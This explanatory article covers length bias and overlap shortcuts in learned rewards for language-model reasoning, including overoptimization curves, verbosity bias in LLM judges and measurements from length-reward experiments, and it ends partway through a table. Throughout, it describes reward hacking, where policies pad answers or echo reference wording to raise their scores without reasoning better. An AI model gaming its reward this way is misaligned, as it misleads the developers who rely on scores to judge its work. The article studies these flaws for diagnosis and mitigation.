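# Length bias and text-overlap shortcuts in learned rewards for reasoning

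## Learned rewards and the shortcuts they can contain

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model, called the policy, writes answers to a set of problems. A reward signal scores each answer, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Length bias and text-overlap shortcuts are faults in this scoring. A reward with a length bias gives a higher score to a longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. A reward with an overlap shortcut gives a higher score to an answer whose wording resembles some other text, usually a worked solution stored with the problem, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A policy trained on such a reward can learn to write longer answers or repeat the expected phrases without reasoning any better.

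No formula measures the quality of an argument, and people judge it too slowly to supply all the scores that training needs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers to each, or some nine million scores for a single pass. Developers therefore reward a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality they want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for what the developers want and $\tilde r$ for the reward that training uses, and they call the reward misspecified when it fails to preserve $r^*$'s ranking of answers. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm because the ranking stays the same, but overrating long answers relative to short ones can change which answer scores highest.

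### Four kinds of reward signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, typically a language model with an output layer that produces a single number, then learns to predict those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let two answers to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The chance that a person prefers the first answer is then

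$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88%. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one.

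This formula does not include an annotator's reasons for preferring an answer. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by relying on any feature that is more common among preferred answers. The labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For mathematics, developers often replace preferences with right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions. The resulting model, which estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, is commonly called an outcome reward model, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024).

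A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it, so its scores can show where a solution goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step-level labels picked better solutions from 500 candidates than those trained on whole-solution labels, at every amount of training data tested. But a process reward model is still learned, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using one opens the steps to gaming, a problem that programmed checks had removed for answers. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds the advantage of step scores less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished answers. It attributes this to noisier signals, perhaps caused by too few step-level labels. These signals can lead to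 severe reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

Many training problems come with a reference solution, a worked answer that a program can compare with the policy's output. Liu and colleagues describe SPARE, a method that aligns the steps of a generated solution with those of the reference and so labels the steps without human annotators. Cruder comparisons count the words or phrases that the two texts share. Shared wording is an unreliable sign of correctness, because a correct solution that takes another approach may share few words with the reference, while a wrong one can repeat almost all of it and differ in a single digit.

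The remaining signal depends only on the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as a reward of 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. Developers call this a verifiable reward. It uses no preference data, so it can't pick up a bias toward long answers from annotators. However, the checker needs a known answer, which much of mathematics and most ordinary argument lack, and it usually gives feedback only once, at the end of a solution that may be very long. It also gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation, as Wang and colleagues stress. These limits are a large part of why developers keep returning to learned rewards for reasoning, despite the shortcuts they can contain.

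### How a reward changes a policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of classical RLHF. The policy $\pi$ writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network, the value model, estimates the score to expect. If the answer beats the estimate, the update makes its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time) more probable, and PPO limits how far any one update can move them. The quantity to maximise is

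$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that text.

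Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and grades them on a curve. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer shares it. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one less. The saving in memory is considerable, because the value model in PPO is typically about as large as the policy. The price, for present purposes, is that only differences within the group count, whatever causes them.

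Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy which maximises the PPO objective can serve as a formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers' rewards. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. The policy can still learn the shortcuts a reward model would, because it fits the same pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-style training also deteriorates when it goes too far, and that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

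In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of answers that reach the user without changing the policy's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of this distribution from the original policy as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$.

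### What makes a feature a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes an answer good. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, draw the case of length as a causal graph for single reasoning steps. For a whole answer the graph looks like this:

```
answer ──> correctness ──> score
answer ──> length ───────> score   (the shortcut)
```

The answer determines both its correctness and its length. The score should depend on the answer only through correctness, so the lower path, through length, should not exist. (Their version also has a node for factors such as fluency, which they judge to have a comparatively minor effect.) The same graph describes the other shortcut if length is replaced with lexical overlap, the share of wording that an answer has in common with a reference. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time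 Intervention* (2026) treats several more surface features in the same way, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, and words repeated from the question.

Length is harder to deal with than exclamation marks because it tends to go together with correctness, even though neither causes the other. Zheng and colleagues note that an extremely short step often fails to convey valid reasoning. A sound reward could therefore give longer answers higher scores on average, so a correlation between length and score is grounds for suspicion but not proof of bias. Length bias proper is the change in score when length varies while meaning and correctness stay fixed. The direct way to measure it is with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ only in length.

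Length is a count of tokens, words or characters. Verbosity is the part of the length that adds no content, such as a restatement of the question or a sum written out twice. Useful detail is length that does add content, such as a step that would otherwise be missing or a check that lets the reader confirm the result. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, accept that rewarding longer outputs may be legitimate when they contain more information, but the learned scores in their experiments followed length far more closely than this would justify. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise refers to prompts on which annotators favour the longer response. A reward that ignored all length, including useful detail, would get some of those prompts wrong.

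### One problem, three answers

A baker buys seven boxes of 12 eggs and uses 59 of the eggs. How many are left? Answer A reads "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs; 84 minus 59 is 25." Answer B does the same arithmetic but takes 90 words, repeating the question first and stating the result twice at the end. Answer C takes 130 words, miscalculates seven times 12 as 74, and gets 15. In this example, a sound reward gives 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, while a length-biased reward gives the same points plus 0.01 for every word.

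| Answer | Words | Result | Sound reward | Length-biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 10 | 25 (right) | 1 | 1.10 |
| B, padded | 90 | 25 (right) | 1 | 1.90 |
| C, long | 130 | 15 (wrong) | 0 | 1.30 |

The sound reward gives A and B the same score. A developer who values brevity might prefer A, but it is hard to think of a reason to prefer B. The biased reward ranks B first and, worse, ranks C, the wrong answer, above A, the short correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the biased reward predicts that a person would choose C over A 55% of the time, compared with 27% for the sound reward.

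The damage depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-3 with the biased reward selects B, which is wordy but right, so someone who tracked only accuracy would not notice the bias. In GRPO on the same three answers, the sound reward gives A and B an advantage of 0.71 each and C −1.41. The biased reward gives B 1.37, C −0.39 and A −0.98, so GRPO pushes A, the short correct answer, down more strongly than C, the wrong one.

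### Why optimisation enlarges a small flaw

The biased reward in the example would appear accurate when grading existing answers. It ranks a right answer above a wrong one whenever the wrong one is less than 100 words longer, so it might make no mistakes on a test set of answers of similar length. But a policy's answers do not stay similar to the test set during training. Each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, and if padding is easier to produce than better reasoning, many of the gains in reward will come from padding.

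GRPO's normalisation can make this worse. Suppose a policy already solves a problem reliably, and a learned reward gives 0.92 to the longest of its four correct answers and 0.90 to each of the others. The longest answer then gets an advantage of 1.73. A single correct answer among three wrong ones would get the same advantage under a 0-or-1 check, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. On problems the policy has mastered, correctness no longer separates the answers, so a tiny preference for length can provide the entire training signal.

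Gao and colleagues measured how optimising against an imperfect reward model affects the reward it is meant to approximate. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, the gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ under best-of-n and $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and every further candidate beyond that point makes the selected answer worse on average. Adding a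 KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Its effect was much like that of stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Simple random error in the proxy would not explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. They conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or the proxy also goes wrong in some other way. A preference for length could be one such way. Among ordinary answers, longer may well mean better up to a point, but a policy optimized against the proxy can go far past that point.

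More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on $M$ closely. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

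These curves may understate the problem of length bias in particular. The gold model in both experiments is itself a learned reward model, so any bias it has toward long answers counts as true quality. If the proxy learns the same bias from the gold model's labels, the policy's answers can grow longer and emptier while both scores rise.

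## How reward models come to prefer longer answers

In most preference datasets, the longer of two answers is preferred somewhat more often. Singhal and colleagues measured how often picking the longer answer would match the preference label in three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the rejected answer came from a prompt with an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". Picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

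Length is a weak predictor of which answer wins any single pair. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a reward model that knows only which answer is longer can lower its average loss from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.673, a 3% reduction. But there may not be much more to gain, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A rule that favors the longer answer is very easy to learn, and at 60% accuracy it already covers 10 of the 23 percentage points between guessing and that level of agreement.

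### Why raters lean towards length

Reward models' preference for longer answers is probably justified in part. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one. They also attribute length bias to imperfect rating criteria and annotators of uneven quality. An annotator who can't easily check whether an answer is right may well take detail as a sign of effort or knowledge.

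Developers often replace human annotators with language models, mainly to save money. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the price of one comparison at about $0.05 with a model and $0.75 with a person. They also asked whether models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. First they generated 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a draw unless both verdicts agreed. When two answers differed greatly in word count, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

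That result doesn't establish a bias, as Saito and colleagues point out, because the longer blog posts may simply have been better. For their second experiment they therefore used human choices as the standard. These came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between replies from an AI assistant. Where people had preferred the longer reply, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with them. Where people had preferred the shorter one, agreement was low, because the models still tended to choose the longer reply. The researchers summarise this as a difference between two error rates:

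$$\text{verbosity bias} = P(\text{error}\mid\text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error}\mid\text{people chose the longer}).$$

GPT-4 was wrong 32.8 percentage points more often when the shorter reply was the right choice than when the longer one was. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 points.

A positive value can reflect sensible guessing under uncertainty as well as a real preference for long text. The people in this dataset also leaned towards longer replies, so a rater who is unsure about a pair will match more human choices by guessing "longer". A rater who knew only the lengths and wanted to agree with people as often as possible would always choose the longer reply and get a bias of 1. The distinction hardly matters for a reward model trained on the resulting labels, since the labels lean further towards longer replies in both cases.

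### From a slight lean to a strong preference

A reward model can turn a slight lean into a strong preference by extrapolating. Suppose that every training pair consists of two answers that differ by one unit of length, say 20 words, and that the longer one wins 60% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model uses length alone and gives each extra unit the same number of points, $w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the best fit satisfies

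$$\sigma(w)=0.6,\qquad w=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

Each extra unit then multiplies the odds in favour of the longer answer by 1.5, which is harmless for one unit but compounds over several.

| Difference in length | Gain in reward | Implied preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 units | 0.8 | 69% |
| 5 units | 2.0 | 88% |
| 10 units | 4.1 | 98% |

The 98% figure comes from applying the slope to a length gap ten times larger than any in the training data, not from a preference that annotators expressed. If half of the training pairs had differed by ten units, and the longer answer had still won only 60% of them, the best-fitting slope would have been about 0.04 and the implied preference at ten units about 61%. The danger of exaggerating the preference for length is therefore greatest when training pairs are close in length and the reward model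 later scores answers that differ much more.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small auxiliary network to predict a real reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A constant slope therefore fits short answers well but would overstate the reward for padding long ones.

### What the trained reward models learned

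The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied date from 2023 and started from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that is small and old by current standards. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers and computed the Pearson correlation between length and score. Averaged over prompts, the correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of some questions needing longer answers than others.

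A correlation of 0.72 can't be compared directly with a lean of 55.7%, so estimating the amplification requires a conversion. If lengths and scores were normally distributed, a correlation of $\rho$ would mean that the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The longer answer would then score higher roughly 76% of the time for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD, whereas it is preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of the labelled pairs. These conversions are rough, and the sampled answers are not the same texts as the labelled pairs.

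The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison. They trained newer base models on Anthropic's HH data and split the test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. People chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.7% of those pairs but on only 56.9% of the pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, which implies that it gave the longer answer the higher score in about 65% of all pairs. For a model built on Gemma2-9B, the accuracies were 80.9% and 47.6%, which implies about 69%. So reward models amplify the preference for longer answers even on ordinary test pairs, before any policy has started to produce unusual text, though much less than in the ten-unit example. By the measure that Saito and colleagues used, the two reward models have biases of about 0.24 and 0.33, and the second is about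 the same as GPT-4's.

The correlation between score and length also depends on how much else the reward model has learned. If a model has learned only a tiny preference for length, its scores hardly differ, but length explains all the differences and the correlation is 1. As the model learns to recognise other qualities, the correlation falls, even if the slope for length stays the same. On WebGPT, the trained reward model agreed with 61.5% of the held-out labels, less than six points above the rule of picking the longer answer. The model had learned so little beyond that rule that a high correlation is not very surprising.

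Training records from Singhal and colleagues fit this picture. They trained each reward model for five passes over its data. After every pass except the first, they recorded its confidence on each training pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For most pairs, the average confidence stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and applied the length rule to each group. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs where the model was confidently right. Where it was confidently wrong, the model had usually given the higher score to a longer, rejected answer. The relation between confidence and length was close to proportional on all three datasets and strongest on WebGPT.

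Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs shapes the reward model, while it learns little from most of the data. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits like verbosity that are still visible after training has reduced many criteria to a single number. Singhal and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the grouping by confidence can't establish it. Any reward model whose scores follow length will be most confident where the lengths differ most, whatever the cause, so the plots partly restate the correlation between length and score.

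### Changing the data

Changing the training data gives a better test of the cause, and Singhal and colleagues tried three changes.

The first was to balance the lengths. They discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter for every size of length difference, in steps of ten tokens. The second was to remove easy pairs by keeping only those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the data. The third was random re-pairing. They added 25% more pairs, each made of a prompt, the answer that had lost the original comparison, and a winning answer to some other prompt. They labeled the losing answer as better because it at least responds to the prompt.

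The table gives the accuracy on held-out labels and the correlation between length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random re-pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

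Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance in the labels caused it there. But accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all three datasets. On WebGPT it was barely above chance, so a reward model without the length cue had learned almost nothing about which answers people prefer. Part of the drop may be an artefact of balancing, which also discards data. And if the held-out pairs still favour longer answers, a reward model that ignores length will miss some pairs it could have judged correctly by length alone.

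RLCD is the exception, because the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias can be hard to remove by balancing alone. But the rejected answers in RLCD come from prompts that ask for unhelpful text, so a reward model could also learn to recognise helpful detail from pairs of equal length. Its scores would then still rise with length on newly sampled answers, because longer answers tend to contain more detail. The correlation of 0.62 is consistent with both explanations.

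Removing the easy pairs lowered the correlation substantially on Stack but hardly at all on WebGPT, where easy pairs should best explain the bias. This suggests that they don't fully explain it.

Random re-pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy. The researchers did not design it to target length, and they don't claim to know exactly why it helps. One likely reason is that the added pairs contradict the rule that longer answers win. In these pairs, answers that lost before, which tend to be short, beat answers that won before, which tend to be long. The added pairs also reward relevance to the question, which is easy to learn and unrelated to length. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 remained after re-pairing.

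A reward model based on the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was only marginally more accurate, so increasing the model size to that scale did not solve the problem. Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter answers depends on its training data. A reward model trained to recognise harmless answers had a correlation with length of about −0.3. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so the labels in this case favoured shorter answers.

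### Measurements on newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four are recent and rank near the top of the public benchmark RewardBench2. The fifth is an older open model based on DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model. Across all the answers in RewardBench2, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the recent ones.

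These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they include legitimate differences between questions with short and long answers. Correlations within a prompt were much smaller. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts and found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 across the five models. On grade-school mathematics problems it was 0.08. The 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72 came from different prompts and answers, so they aren't directly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

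Better training data probably explains much of the improvement. Fein and colleagues report that the developers of the recent models curated their training sets to remove the preference for verbose answers. For three of the models, the Skywork-V2 series, this meant selecting 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, according to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

Without that effort, a modern base model still learns the shortcut. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an earlier, openly available Skywork dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. When both answers had the same style, the reward model chose the correct one 70.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.6% when the correct answer had the richer style and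 fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer did. Because the benchmark varies length and formatting together, these results can't show how much of the 45-point difference is due to length alone.

General-purpose language models used as judges vary just as widely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

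| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may well be neutral. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly are not. All five models date from 2024 and 2025. A developer labeling preference pairs with one of them would have got quite different data depending on the model.

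### When a preference for length is justified

One objection is that longer answers are often better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some users explicitly ask for detailed replies, and they leave open whether an ideal reward would have zero correlation with length. Saito and colleagues borrow their measure from fairness research, but note that a judgement of an answer should take its verbosity into account, whereas a hiring decision should not depend on an applicant's gender at all. They therefore compare error rates, measured against human choices, rather than requiring a rater to pick long and short answers equally often.

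*Reward Bias Substitution* offers a more formal criterion, based on the prompt and a list of measurable features of an answer. Length is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Otherwise, length is relevant. The result depends on which features are listed. For example, if the list omits the number of necessary steps in a solution, length will look relevant because it stands in for that number.

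According to the paper, many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons equally well. If detailed answers are nearly always long in the data, a reward for detail and a reward for length fit the labels about equally well. More preference data of the same kind will not distinguish the two. That requires answers where detail and length diverge, which somebody has to create or find.

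One way is to use counterfactual pairs, such as the expanded answers in Soumik's study. Soumik also ran the reverse test, with 25 pairs in which one answer was a mechanically truncated version of the other. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This rules out a simple preference for short answers in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For the Llama and Gemini judges, the result is little evidence of whether their preference is justified, because the complete answer was also the longer one and a judge that only counted words would have scored perfectly.

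Pairs of answers that people rate as equally good also provide evidence, because a sound judge should choose the longer answer about as often as the shorter one. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs to test models that evaluate spoken replies and found that every model favoured the longer reply. Pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer are the hardest test. A reward model that uses length only as a sign of content should do about as well on these pairs as on others of similar difficulty. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects them from a set of 140,000 human comparisons, along with pairs in which people preferred the plainer formatting.

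Reasoning tasks allow a firmer standard, because correctness doesn't depend on taste. Fein and colleagues require a reward to be neutral about length only between equally correct answers, and above all they require that length not lift a wrong answer above a right one. To test this, they took grade-school mathematics problems and prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer that a language model had expanded from about 170 words to about 480. The DeBERTa reward model scored the original correct answer higher than the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It scored the expanded correct answer higher than the incorrect one 83.7% of the time.

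The extra words must have produced most of that jump, because the reward model had just failed to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length. A benchmark made of such pairs would still record the jump as an improvement in accuracy. The expansion added explanation, which some readers might value, but it made the solution no more correct. The four recent models moved in the other direction and became less accurate when the correct answer was long. This kind of test is much harder to set up outside mathematics and other checkable subjects, because someone has to judge whether the extra text is worth reading, and the usual judges are the same people and models whose preference for length is in question.

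## How policy training turns a preference for length into longer answers

A reward model that only slightly favours longer answers can produce a policy that hardly ever writes a short one. The cause is the training objective. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a short answer and a longer one of the same quality, and the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that half point predicts that 62% of people would choose the longer answer. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy would also write the longer answer 62% of the time. Developers use much smaller values. At $\beta=0.04$,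 the setting that Singhal and colleagues used, the odds in favour of the longer answer are $e^{12.5}$, or roughly 270,000 to 1. Tripling the penalty still leaves odds of about 65 to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

### Longer answers under PPO

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers grow during RLHF, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues were the first to show thoroughly how much this growth matters. They ran PPO for 150 to 200 updates on versions of Llama-7B already fine-tuned on example answers, using their WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. Mean answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They capped answers at about 256 tokens when sampling, so practically every Stack answer reached the limit, and many WebGPT answers must have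 come close. The increases would probably have been larger without the cap.

One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the policy began with much the same point, then added that moving during sleep is uncomfortable, that a fall could cause injury, that some people choose to lie still, and that medication can help with certain disorders. It concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which contradicts its opening sentence. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model picked paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options fail. The extra text is therefore sometimes useful, and length alone doesn't show how much a policy has improved.

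### How much of the reward gain comes from length

To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues defined the non-length reward gain. They sorted answers into groups by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. The measure is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right),$$

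where $n_b$ counts the answers in group $b$ from both policies together and $N$ is the total.

An invented example with only two groups makes the calculation easier to follow.

| Answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% of answers, reward 0 | 20% of answers, reward 0.1 |
| Long | 20% of answers, reward 1 | 80% of answers, reward 1.1 |
| Mean reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The mean reward rises by 0.7, but rewards within each group rise by only 0.1. This 0.1 is the non-length reward gain, and it makes up 14% of the total. The other 0.6 appears because 60% of the answers moved from the short group to the long one, where rewards are one point higher. Someone who saw only the mean reward would mistake this for a large improvement.

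In the real experiments, the non-length share was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The researchers attribute the high figure for Stack to the starting model's answers, which were already near the length limit, so further reward had to come from other features. They add that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is imprecise. After PPO, few answers were as short as the starting model's, so few length groups contained enough answers from both models to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, and the non-length share was 15%. The measure also counts any useful detail that comes with greater length as a length effect. A share of 2% therefore means that reward scores barely improved among answers of a given length, not that the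 other 98% of the improvement was padding.

### Rewarding nothing but length

If most of the learned reward's effect comes from length, a reward that ignores everything else should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which gives 1 point to an answer of exactly $L$ tokens and less to anything shorter or longer. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset.

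| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so the length reward and the learned reward are indistinguishable on all three datasets. The learned reward required thousands of preference labels but, by this measure, did no better than a token count.

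The simulated annotators may favour long answers, as the researchers warn, but that can't fully explain the length-trained policy's win rate. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the policy's typical answer, yet it won far less often. The KL penalty seems to matter here. Without it, the length reward produced answers of 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is heavily penalised because it is improbable under the starting model, so the policy can write more with the least penalty by adding description. If so, the length reward would be a crude reward for detail, and a rising win rate would be weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything about quality.

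### The reward model or the algorithm

PPO itself could still cause some of the length growth, so the researchers tried four changes to the algorithm while keeping the reward model the same. First, they raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Second, they rescaled each reward by a running mean and standard deviation to damp fluctuations. Third, they subtracted a length penalty scaled to the usual spread of rewards. Fourth, they excluded answers over a length threshold from the updates and replaced them with other answers from the same batch. The table gives mean length and win rate against standard PPO, whose own win rate is 50% by definition.

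| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
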